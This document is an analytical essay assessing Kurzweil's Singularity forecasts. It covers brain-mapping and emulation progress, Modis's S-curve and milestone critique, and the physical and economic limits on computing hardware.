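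| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished in 2025 | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 (female brain); 166,700 (male, with nerve cord) | Both complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 120,000 neurons | About a million |
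| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 104 neurons fully checked | Small samples in patients |

The mouse volume, published in 2025, comes from the visual cortex and contains 523 million synapses. It is about 0.2 percent of the brain, and people have checked only a small part of the tracing. The human sample is roughly a millionth of a brain. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented the male fly map as the largest brain map to date. The map includes the nerve cord that carries signals to and from the body.

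These maps show that scanning doesn't need nanobots, but researchers made them all from dead, sliced tissue. Recording is also falling behind mapping. Researchers can take years to map a preserved brain, but they have to record a living one as it works, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells in large brains to remain sparse. Jones's point about unmeasured quantities therefore still stands. A newer technique may help by swelling the tissue with a polymer until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Dyes can then mark particular proteins, which would add some of the molecular detail that Jones said a wiring diagram leaves out.

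### What the simulations reproduce

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which behaves like a brain because it works in the same way, from a simulation, which only matches the brain's output. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it didn't.

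The most informative attempt so far is a model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Each of its roughly 140,000 neurons adds up incoming signals, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little else it contains. Every neuron has the same threshold, delay and other settings. The strength of a connection is simply

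w = c × n,

where n is the number of synapses, counted as negative if they inhibit the receiving neuron, and c is a single constant for the whole brain, which the team chose by trial and error.

When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the wiring to neurons that real flies need to begin feeding. The model also reproduced a grooming circuit. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives its accuracy as 95 percent and Nexithon Technologies as 91, but both figures can apply only to the few responses the team tested. Most of the virtual brain was inactive, according to Schons, and the model does not fly, court or learn.

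A model without molecules identified the right circuits, which is evidence against the strongest version of Jones's claim. But flies are a favourable case. Mineault notes that their wiring varies little between individuals and accounts for much of their behaviour, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. An upload would have to preserve what a person had learned.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected this model to a simulated body that walked, groomed and drank. The model still could not form memories. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had released the code for the brain, largely the 2024 model, but not for the new link between brain and body.

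That link could produce much of the movement by itself. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a deliberately absurd model, which connected a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a fly, though the worm's brain has nothing to do with walking. Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence of a faithful copy. Mineault, who wrote that "we have not uploaded flies", made a similar complaint about the demonstrations that followed the male fly map, including one in which a virtual fly played a video game after heavy training on a single music track.

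Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain do not reproduce its wiring. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, which was more a test of the computer than of any theory of the brain. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. Schons explains that the researchers estimated the connections from a magnetic resonance scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

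Kurzweil's hardware estimate has held up rather well. Schons calculates that simulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 10¹⁹ operations per second, the same as Kurzweil's figure for uploading. That would require about 20,000 graphics processors, however, not the thousand dollars' worth of equipment Kurzweil forecast. Simulating every molecule would take vastly more computing power. For simpler models, the main shortage is experimental data, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the longer report.

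### Cost, and whose brain it would be

The British research charity Wellcome estimated in *Scaling connectomics* (2023) that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracing by hand another $7–21 billion. Google has since released software that reduces the checking about eightyfold, which would cut that cost to roughly $90–260 million. Schons now thinks a first mouse map could cost about $100 million to a few hundred million. Simple scaling puts the cost of a human map at about $100 billion.

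The long-term cost trend is less encouraging. Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm, in the 1980s, and costs about $100 per neuron for small animals today, so the cost has halved roughly every five years. For a mouse, checking the map alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the full cost would have to fall to about a cent per neuron. That would take almost ninety years at the historical rate, or about seventeen at the yearly doubling Kurzweil claimed for brain scanning. The new software may well have made costs fall faster than the historical rate, but nobody has yet used it on a whole mammalian brain.

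| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | Claimed for the fly, 2026 | By 2028 | Long-term goal |
| Schons | Three to eight years | 2030s, about $1 billion | Late 2040s, tens of billions of dollars |

Eon's date for the mouse looks much too early, since the American government's mapping project aims to scan only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Schons calls his dates optimistic and says the human one could be 20 to 50 years late. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives similar estimates, but one of the institute's scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, so its forecast is not independent. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) found a significant chance of human emulation before 2064 if it is feasible at all. The early dates in his model came mostly from cases where a coarse copy was good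 enough, so the date also depends on the answer to Jones's question about detail.

None of these forecasts is for uploading in Kurzweil's sense, which means copying a particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many people, which would produce a generic human brain with nobody's memories. Even his optimistic date for a generic brain is later than the early 2040s, when Kurzweil now expects uploading.

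Experiments have so far tested Jones's claims about wiring but not his claim about molecules. He was right that mapping would destroy the brain and that a map would leave out much of what a simulation needs, but research on the fly shows that wiring alone can explain more than he allowed, at least for simple, inborn behaviour. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google has taken a first step towards testing the claim about molecules by recording 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then scanning the same animal's brain. Once researchers have traced the wiring, they can check how well a model built from it predicts the recorded activity, and whether adding molecular detail improves the prediction.

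Learning is further from being tested, because no whole-brain model yet includes all the ways experience changes a brain. A modest test of uploading would be to teach an animal something, build a copy of its brain from a scan, and check whether the copy remembers it. Nobody appears to have done this, even with a worm.

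## Modis's objection that exponentials are S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who founded the Swiss forecasting consultancy Growth Dynamics, objected to extending exponential curves at all. "Nothing in nature follows a pure exponential," he wrote in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), his review of *The Singularity Is Near* for the journal Technological Forecasting & Social Change. Kurzweil criticises forecasters who extend straight lines on ordinary graph paper. Modis complained that Kurzweil does the same on logarithmic paper, where an exponential curve becomes a straight line.

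### The logistic equation

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, expanded the review into a book chapter built on the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve. Biologists use it to describe rabbits multiplying in a fenced field. The growth rate depends both on how many rabbits there are and on how much room is left:

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M).

Here X is the quantity, M is its ceiling and α is the growth rate at the start. While X is tiny compared with M, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the growth is exponential. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of M, and then it slows. The solution is

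X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the time of the midpoint. Long before t₀ this is almost the same as the exponential E(t) = M × e^(α(t − t₀)).

To find how far apart the two curves are, let p be the fraction of the ceiling already reached, so that X = pM. Rearranging the solution gives e^(α(t − t₀)) = p/(1 − p), and therefore E = M × p/(1 − p). The gap between the curves, as a fraction of X, is

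(E − X)/X = 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p).

When the S-curve reaches 1 percent of its ceiling, the exponential is 1 percent above it. At 13 percent of the ceiling the gap is 15 percent, which Modis thought most people would accept as a clear difference. At the midpoint the exponential is twice as high.

As an example, the table compares a pure exponential with two S-curves that have ceilings of a thousand and a million. All three start at 1 and at first double every year.

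| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Gap from the lower S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 128 | 13% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 | 102% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 8,125 | 819% |

Early data cannot reveal the ceiling of an S-curve. In year 5, a measurement error of a few percent would hide the difference between the two curves, even though one ceiling is a thousand times the other. The gap between them reaches 15 percent only when the lower curve is fewer than three doublings from its midpoint.

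Modis's own S-curve fits to world population, for example, produced two ceilings that differ almost two-hundredfold. Data from 1900 to 2009 gave a ceiling of about 9 billion. Data since the time of Christ, in fifty-year steps, gave 1.75 trillion, to be reached around 2700. He gave the second figure an uncertainty of up to 75 percent, far too little to explain the difference, and admitted that such a distant date was closer to fiction than to science.

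Modis also attacked Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time of computing shrinks, a pattern Kurzweil finds when he divides performance by price. If performance grows as e^(at) and price falls as e^(−bt), the ratio grows as e^((a+b)t), which is faster than either but still has a constant doubling time. The doubling time shrinks only while a or b is rising, and on logistic curves both eventually fall. This removes any mathematical reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking, which the 2045 date depends on. It doesn't refute Kurzweil's historical data, in which the doubling time fell from three years to one over the twentieth century.

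### Estimating the ceiling from the "knee"

Modis could not determine a ceiling from the data alone, so he tried to infer one from what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of an exponential, where it seems to shoot upwards. He first showed that an exponential has no knee. It grows at the same percentage rate throughout, so stretching the vertical axis moves the apparent bend to an earlier date.

Modis then redefined the knee as the point when a trend begins to affect society seriously. He argued that this cannot happen much below a tenth of the ceiling, just as a tree seedling less than a tenth of its final height is still vulnerable to rabbits. It also cannot happen much above 13 percent, because the S-curve would already have visibly diverged from the exponential. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) concluded that any trend now approaching its knee can grow only by another factor of seven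 to ten.

Supercomputers have broken that rule. The fastest one in early 2011 performed about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. By 2025, El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸, roughly 700 times as many.

In his 2006 review, Modis had applied the rule differently. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that supercomputers would follow Kurzweil's curve until a knee in 2045 and then grow less than a hundredfold. That gave a ceiling below 10²⁵ operations a second, against Kurzweil's 10⁵⁰. If he had put the knee in 2011, the same hundredfold allowance would have given a ceiling of about 2.6 × 10¹⁷, which El Capitan has already passed. The ceiling depends almost entirely on where the forecaster puts the knee, and Modis himself had complained that this was a matter of opinion.

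### Can new S-curves keep replacing old ones?

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns allows for S-curves, provided that a new technology always arrives in time to succeed the old one. He pointed out that this had happened four times in computing, as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, then single transistors and finally integrated circuits. Computation per dollar kept rising exponentially through all five technologies. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to reach the end of their S-curve before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to succeed them.

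Modis did not address this argument in his review, and he admitted that he had given up on the book around page 150. He later replied that a chain of S-curves usually adds up to one large S-curve, which also levels off. His example was the stable chemical elements, which chemists discovered in four waves over three centuries until they had found them all. He also argued that growth slows between S-curves, so the chain is bumpier than Kurzweil's smooth line.

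The first answer is right, but Kurzweil had already accepted it. He agreed that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but thought civilisation would not come near that limit until late in this century. He and Modis therefore disagreed only about the height of the large S-curve, and past growth could not settle that. At El Capitan's speed, a logistic S-curve with Modis's ceiling of 10²⁵ differs from a pure exponential by about 0.00002 percent. With Kurzweil's ceiling the difference is even smaller, and nobody could measure either one.

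The second answer matters more in practice. American oil production, one of Modis's favourite examples, followed an S-curve closely for about 150 years. Annual output peaked in 1970 and had fallen by almost half by 2008. Fracking then opened new deposits, and output rose from about 5 million barrels a day to more than 13 million. A new curve did follow the old one, as Kurzweil would expect, but only after nearly forty years. A pause half as long in computing would delay the Singularity well past Kurzweil's date of 2045.

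Kurzweil took shortening product cycles as a sign of acceleration, but Modis argued that they can be a sign of exhaustion. In his model, the component curves are longest in the middle of the large S-curve and become shorter and smaller towards its end. He suggested that a worker loading boxes at a computer factory who noticed the product names changing three times as often as before could deduce that the technology was about 87 percent used up.

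Modis applied his method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before its successor appeared, and the next two versions lasted about half as long, so he judged the technology to be between 69 and 80 percent exhausted and expected its growth to end by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then lasted more than six years, longer than XP. By that time Microsoft had begun to deliver changes through regular updates, which made the time between versions a poor measure of growth, but the method had not predicted this.

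### The 28 milestones

Kurzweil's book opens with evidence that Modis had collected. For articles published in 2002 and 2003, Modis gathered lists of the great turning points since the Big Bang, with a total of 302 entries. The entries formed clusters, and he averaged the dates in each cluster to get 28 "canonical" milestones. The 27th, dated to about 1950, combines nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA. The 28th, dated to 1995, combines the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

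On a graph with logarithmic scales, the gaps between milestones shrink along a nearly straight line. Kurzweil printed several versions of this graph and wrote that the acceleration did not depend on his choice of events, because it appeared in fifteen different lists.

Modis replied that the lists were much weaker than that. One consisted of his own guesses. Another, from the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, had come without dates, so Modis had added them. A third was a biology professor's homework assignment, posted on a website that had since disappeared. Kurzweil had counted fifteen lists, but one was Modis's average of thirteen of the others. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" covered the whole period with its own dates. This is a serious criticism of Kurzweil's claim that the lists were independent, but it applies equally to the forecasts Modis made from the same lists.

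To make those forecasts, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important. If I is that importance and ΔT is the wait until the next milestone, the change is

ΔC = I/ΔT,

so a milestone with a wait of 45 years brings twice as much change as one with a wait of 90. He plotted the change against the milestone's number and fitted two curves, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic.

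The exponential fit leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense. Each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so each wait is about 0.47 times as long. After a milestone in 2009, the next waits are 6.5, 3.1, 1.5 and 0.7 years, and so on. Together, the waits add up to 6.5/(1 − 0.47), or about twelve years, so the fit puts infinitely many milestones between 2009 and about 2022. With the logistic fit, the waits grow longer.

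| Milestone after 1995 | Exponential fit | Logistic fit | Modis's revised dates (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 | 2023 (AI, counted as having arrived) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2092 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 | 2163 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 | 2310 |

### How the two fits have done

Modis (2024) wrote in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, first published in 2022, that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential fit had appeared. He still expected the next milestone in 2033 and suggested that it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

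Modis soon changed his mind about AI. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counted AI as a milestone dated 2023, comparable to the internet, and moved his forecast for the next milestone to between 2050 and 2052.

By Modis's count, the exponential fit has failed completely, because it predicted five milestones and infinite change, and only one milestone has occurred. The logistic fit did better, but it predicted a wait of 38 years after 1995, and the actual wait was 28. That ten-year error was enough to move the fifth date in the table by two centuries, so the later dates deserve very little confidence.

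It would be unfair to blame Kurzweil for the whole failure, because he calculated his 2045 date from computing power, not from milestones. He also denied that he meant anything infinite. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past, where densities are large but finite.

But Kurzweil did claim in 2005 that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade, which allows a gentler test. If consecutive milestones came in 1950 and 1995 and the rate doubles every ten years, the next should have come in about 2005, and there should have been about eight after 1995 by the end of 2026. Modis has counted one. A supporter of Kurzweil might add smartphones, gene editing, messenger RNA vaccines and reusable rockets, but would still have to argue that each matters as much as nuclear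 energy, the transistor and DNA together.

Modis's revised data do not show a slowdown either. By the dates in his 2025 paper, the last three waits between milestones were about 55, 44 and 28 years. They shrank less steeply than an exponential would require, but they still shrank. The slowdown he predicts would only begin with the wait from 2023 to about 2050. Another milestone as large as AI before the late 2040s would count strongly against his prediction.

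He also noted that world population growth peaked about 25 years before his curve of change, roughly the time a newborn takes to become a productive adult. He conceded that this does not prove a causal link. The parallel is also weak support because one of the two curves has not yet declined.

His conclusions have become more cautious. In 2012 he wrote that the Singularity "cannot happen". In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he still expects a cluster of milestones around 2050, but calls the method approximate and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

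### Who chooses the milestones?

For the 2025 paper, Modis reduced the history to 14 milestones, all concerning humans, and wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates for help. He ended up with 128 entries. Most came from four lists: Sagan's, Boyer's, one he had drawn up with a colleague, and one he got from ChatGPT and edited. Two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions.

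The dates changed too, with the taming of fire moving from 325,000 years ago in the earlier list to 700,000 in the new one, and agriculture from about 19,000 years ago to about 10,000. Modis estimated errors from the spread of dates within each cluster, but he did not estimate the error from choosing the wrong events or sources.

The recent dates largely determine the forecast. Modis dates a milestone to when society begins to feel its effects, and for AI he chose 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Someone else might choose 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins. The first milestone would then have come three years after the exponential fit's date and 21 years before the logistic fit's. The exponential fit would still have failed on the next four, but the logistic fit would look much worse.

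The ranking of AI is just as uncertain. In Modis's formula, the change a milestone brings depends on the wait until the next one, so nobody can calculate AI's contribution yet. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), Modis expected it to be somewhat smaller than the internet's, but two years later he expected it to be slightly larger. He made both estimates by extending a fitted curve, not by measuring anything AI had done.

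A bias towards recent events could also produce the whole pattern without any acceleration. If people remember about three great events from between 10 and 100 years ago, about three from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, the gaps between events will shrink steadily towards the present, whatever actually happened. A historian in 1500 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500. The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in his online book, The Technium, arguing that on such graphs the singularity always appears to be "just about now".

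Modis conceded much of this in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list, and he doubted that anyone would remember it, or perhaps even the internet, in a thousand years. He wrote that forgetting "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". His 2025 list gives AI, big data and social media as the milestone for 2023.

By then he had answered the objection by arguing that the forecast depends mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, and that historians are unlikely to have forgotten anything very important from that period. This is reasonable, but it does not address the opposite error of overrating something new, which is a risk because his latest milestone was two years old when he published.

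### Modis's other forecasts

The 2012 chapter also argued that several of Kurzweil's trends were already levelling off. These forecasts are easier to check than milestones.

**Transistors.** Modis fitted an S-curve to the number of transistors in Intel's processors. He allowed for three more generations, an increase of less than eight times, with a ceiling by the late 2020s. The newest processor on his graph, Intel's Poulson, was a single server chip of 544 square millimetres with 3.1 billion transistors. IBM's Telum II, a single server chip of about 600 square millimetres announced in 2024, has 43 billion, or 14 times as many. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion, but it is a less fair comparison because it is a graphics processor made from two large chips.

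That is well above Modis's ceiling but far below the 64-fold increase that doubling every two years would have produced. The doubling time had stretched to a little over three years, so Modis was right that growth would slow, but his ceiling was too low. Kurzweil correctly predicted that integrated circuits would falter by about 2020, but molecular computing has not replaced them.

Modis declared the internet rush over for the time being. He thought the share of people using the internet had reached its ceiling of 72 percent in the United States and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected it to level off at 33 percent within ten years. He expected more growth there eventually, but only after about a decade of slow growth while poorer countries built the necessary infrastructure.

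Internet use now exceeds 90 percent in the United States and the European Union. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 6 billion people were online in 2025, which implies that roughly 70 percent of people outside those two regions were online. Cheap smartphones and mobile networks arrived without the pause Modis expected. This was his clearest failure, and it supports Kurzweil's view that a new S-curve can begin before the old one has flattened.

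Kurzweil presented US economic output as an exponential and gave a correlation close to 1 as proof of a good fit. Modis objected that a high correlation is poor evidence for a particular curve, since any two sloping straight lines correlate perfectly even if one is steep and the other nearly flat. Using chi-squared, a better test that adds up the squared errors, he found that a logistic curve fitted about three times as well as the exponential. The logistic curve's midpoint fell in about 2013, so he expected growth to slow progressively from then on.

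On a logistic curve, the amount added each year falls after the midpoint, but the amount added to output rose. Output grew by an average of about $500 billion a year between 2013 and 2024, compared with about $300 billion a year in the previous eleven years (in 2017 dollars). Percentage growth rose from about 1.9 to 2.4 percent a year, though the earlier period includes the financial crisis. Modis's statistical criticism was sound, but his forecast was wrong. Kurzweil's exponential does not fit well either, because growth was faster than 3 percent a year for much of the period after the Second World War.

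Modis thought that computing power would fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of Kurzweil's figure of 10⁵⁰, mostly because people would stop wanting more. He pointed out that buyers no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. Kurzweil's figure is too far off to test, but demand for computing has so far grown. Nvidia's sales to data centres rose from about $15 billion to $115 billion in the two years to January 2025, largely because of AI. Drivers can use only so much speed, but people have repeatedly found new uses for computing as it became cheaper.

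One of Modis's older forecasts did much better. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3 percent of American deaths in the 1990s, when others feared continued exponential growth. The share leveled off by about 1995, before new drugs reduced it. AIDS already caused close to 1 percent of deaths in 1988, so the curve was probably more than a third of the way to its ceiling and already slowing measurably. When he forecast internet use, the data outside the rich countries did not yet show such a slowdown, because use there was still low, and a new technology was about to raise the ceiling.

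### Why the argument gives no date

Modis established that a good exponential fit is no evidence that growth will continue, because the early part of an S-curve fits equally well. Anyone who extends such a curve for decades has to explain why growth won't level off sooner. Kurzweil's explanation is that a successor technology always arrives, but he bases this on four transitions in computing, which provide little evidence about fields with no such record, such as mechanosynthesis.

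But to rule out the Singularity, Modis needed to show that the ceiling on growth was too low for it, not just that a ceiling existed. The Singularity as Kurzweil defined it in 2005 requires a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is a finite figure. If the ceiling is higher than that, growth can pass through the Singularity and level off afterwards, as Kurzweil said it would; if it is lower, the Singularity will not happen. The logistic equation allows either outcome, depending on the value of M, the ceiling.

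The equation also cannot determine M while p is small. M has to be estimated from other information: the size of atoms, the price of a chip factory and the amount customers will pay. Much of this information is now available for computing, because engineers have begun to reach the limits of silicon.

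## The limits of chips and the rising cost of progress

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is an electrical switch, and the largest processors now contain more than a hundred billion of them. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. He predicted that the number of components on a chip would increase from about 60 to 60,000 in ten years, doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. The semiconductor industry planned its research around his forecast, so the forecast became partly a target.

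The price of transistors fell along with their size. In a 2003 talk, *No Exponential is Forever*, Moore estimated that the average price of a transistor had fallen from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar in roughly 35 years. He also said that no physical quantity can change exponentially for ever, and he was already worried about heat.

### Why faster chips became hotter

For three decades engineers could shrink transistors without making chips run hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is

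P = CV²f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers reduce every dimension, and the voltage, by a factor s. The capacitance falls by s, V² falls by s², and the smaller transistor can switch s times as often. Its power therefore falls by s². Its area also falls by s², so each square millimetre of chip gives off the same heat as before. With s at about 1.4, each new generation had twice as many transistors, running 40 percent faster, on the same power.

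Dennard's rule failed around 2005 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Some current leaks even below the threshold, because thermal motion gives a few electrons enough energy to get across. In an ideal transistor of any size at room temperature, this leakage grows tenfold for every 60-millivolt cut in the threshold, so a cut of 0.2 volts would multiply it about two thousand times. Electrons also tunnelled through the insulating layer under the gate, which by 2003 was only a couple of nanometres thick. Moore described a new insulator that reduced this tunnelling a hundredfold, but it could not stop the thermal leakage.

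Once the voltage stops falling, a transistor that shrinks and speeds up uses as much power as before, so fitting twice as many into the same area doubles the heat. Moore joked that he did not want a kilowatt in his laptop. In 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz processor and soon began putting several processors on each chip. Its fastest desktop model ran at 3.8 gigahertz that year. Twenty years later the fastest reached only a little over 6 gigahertz, in short bursts.

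Transistor counts kept rising, but programmers had to divide a task among many processors to benefit. AI suited this well, because neural networks consist mostly of multiplications that a chip can do in parallel. Data centres can also handle heat that a laptop cannot, and Nvidia's B200 chip draws about a kilowatt.

### How much room physics leaves

Rolf Landauer, another IBM physicist, identified a more basic limit in 1961. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states (0 or 1) become one. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the memory loses, which means the computer must give off heat. The minimum is

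E = kT ln 2,

or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Experimenters in France came close to this value in 2012 by erasing a bit stored in the position of a tiny bead.

Present chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit. A B200 performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second and uses some 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each, about 160 million times the limit for one bit. An operation involves very roughly a thousand logic steps, so each step uses around 160,000 times the limit. Much of that energy goes into moving data.

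Engineers cannot reach the Landauer limit in practice, because thermal noise would cause too many errors. A switch that uses energy E has a probability of about e^(−E/kT) of making a thermal error each time it switches. A chip with 200 billion transistors switching two billion times a second needs an E of about 65kT, or about ninety times the Landauer limit, to make less than one such error a year. Efficiency could then improve by a factor of perhaps 1,700, or eleven doublings. If it doubled every two years, ordinary chips would reach this minimum energy in the late 2040s.

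Kurzweil's 2045 forecast assumes that a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, at the Landauer limit, the machine would draw about 290 kilowatts. With a thousand erasures per calculation, it would draw 290 megawatts, as much as a large data centre, and an hour's electricity would cost many times more than the machine.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil proposed avoiding this limit with reversible computing, in which a machine keeps enough information to run each step backwards and so never has to erase anything. The theory is sound, but no commercial processor works that way. His date therefore depends on two unproven technologies, reversible computing and molecular nanotechnology.

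### Moore's doubts and Kurzweil's successor

Moore called himself a sceptic of the Singularity in a 2008 interview quoted by Future Timeline (2023). *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford student essay, attributes his doubt to the complexity of the brain and to his view that a machine would need more than intellectual ability to match a person and keep improving itself. These reasons concern the brain more than chips, and Moore had no special expertise in the brain.

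He had often been too pessimistic about chips. He recalled expecting that manufacturers would never print features smaller than one micrometre, and later a quarter of a micrometre. By 2003 they were printing 50-nanometre lines using light with a wavelength nearly four times the width of the lines. He also guessed that the supply voltage could not fall much below one volt, and he was nearly right.

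Other forecasters were also wrong. According to Fortune (2024), experts expected miniaturisation to end in 2010 and then in 2020, but it continued past both dates. Chip names such as "5 nanometres" make transistors sound closer to atomic size than they are, since neighbouring transistors on such a chip are about fifty nanometres apart. Moore told Physics World that the apparent limits kept moving further away, but he saw no way round the speed of light or the size of atoms.

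In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest and that three-dimensional molecular computing would succeed it. Soon afterwards he described a "universal belief" that this successor was feasible and would arrive well before Moore's law ran out. In 2007 he said that a circuit based on carbon nanotubes would reach the market the next year.

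No nanotube circuit has become a mass-market product since. The most advanced one is probably a processor that an MIT team built in 2019. It has about 14,000 nanotube transistors, fewer than Intel put on a chip in 1978. Moore had given a good reason for doubt in 2005, which was that integrated circuits had taken more than $100 billion of cumulative investment. He thought a rival was unlikely to start from a small base and replace them.

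Kurzweil was partly right that chips would become three-dimensional. Manufacturers now make flash memory with more than 200 layers, and they place stacks of memory chips next to AI processors. But they make these stacks from silicon by the usual methods. Stacking processors is harder because heat from the inner layers has to escape through the others.

### Checking the 75-quadrillion-fold gain

Kurzweil prefers to measure price-performance because it includes every kind of improvement, not just smaller transistors. He told both Science Friday and TWiT that it has grown 75-quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings over the 84 years to 2023, or one every year and a half.

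The two figures he gave Science Friday do not quite match this total. They were 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar for 1939 and 135 billion for the latest machine, a ratio of only 19 quadrillion. The difference is two doublings out of 56, which hardly affects the trend. He also said that about a trillion calculations per second would match a human, a ten-thousandth of his 2005 estimate. He may have misspoken, since that much computing would cost less than eight dollars at his latest figure.

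Independent data support the long trend. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) found that performance per dollar grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every 1.6 years. But it found little improvement before the Second World War, perhaps tenfold in a century, so the smooth exponential started later than Kurzweil's charts suggest.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
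|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's chart | 1939–2023 | 1.5 years |
| Nordhaus's estimate | 1940–2001 | 1.6 years |
| Nvidia's P100 compared with its GB300 | 2016–2025 | 1.7 years |
| Average AI chip sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
| Kurzweil's claim in 2001 and 2005 | Then current | 1 year |
| Pace needed for 2045 | Early 2030s onwards | 5–6 months |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then rose rapidly as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch also estimates that the GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. If performance per dollar had doubled every year, the gain would have been about 500 times.

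Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting cheaper at roughly its historical rate, even after Dennard's rule failed. Many engineers in 2005 would have expected worse. But he was wrong that the doubling time for price-performance shrinks. In 2001 he wrote that it had fallen from three years before 1950 to two and then to one. If it had, price-performance would by now have grown some 6,000 times more than his own chart shows. In 2024 he described the chart as an "absolutely straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant doubling time.

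A doubling time of 1.7 years puts Kurzweil's milestones much later than he forecast. At the end of 2025, a thousand dollars bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second, if each counts as a calculation. At that rate of doubling, it would buy 10¹⁷ in about 2041, rather than in the early 2030s as Kurzweil expected, and 10²⁶, his figure for the Singularity, in about 2092. Given Epoch AI's margin of error for the doubling time, the Singularity figure could be reached anywhere from about 2080 to 2116, assuming that physics permits such a machine.

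### Better chips, specialised chips and more money

The computing power used to train AI has grown much faster than price-performance. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has increased fivefold every year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Although this resembles the accelerating growth Kurzweil predicted, only one of its three sources is the steady improvement he described.

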